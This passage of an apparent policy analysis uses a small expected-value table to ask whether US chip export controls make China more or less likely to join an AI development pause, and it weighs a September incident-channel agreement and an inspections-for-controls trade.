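| Situation | Value of joining the pause | Chance of winning if it sprints and avoids catastrophe | It joins the pause if a catastrophe would cost it more than |
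|---|---|---|---|
| No chip controls | 40 | 100% | 300 |
| Controls make winning less likely | 40 | 60% | 73 |
| Controls also make the pause unattractive | 5 | 60% | 307 |

In the middle row, a sprint brings 0.85 × 0.6 × 100 = 51 points before counting losses from a catastrophe, only 11 more than pausing. A 15% chance of losing 73 points is enough to cancel that advantage. Controls therefore help if they mainly reduce China's chance of winning. In the last row, the pause would leave China permanently behind and still cut off from chips, so China has slightly more reason to sprint than it would without controls.

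The September agreement shows that the two governments can talk while the controls remain, but China gives up very little by joining an incident channel, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether it would accept a pause. The United States could make a pause more attractive by offering to relax some controls in return for inspections. Supporters of the controls could fairly object that China could expel the inspectors in a day and keep any chips already delivered.
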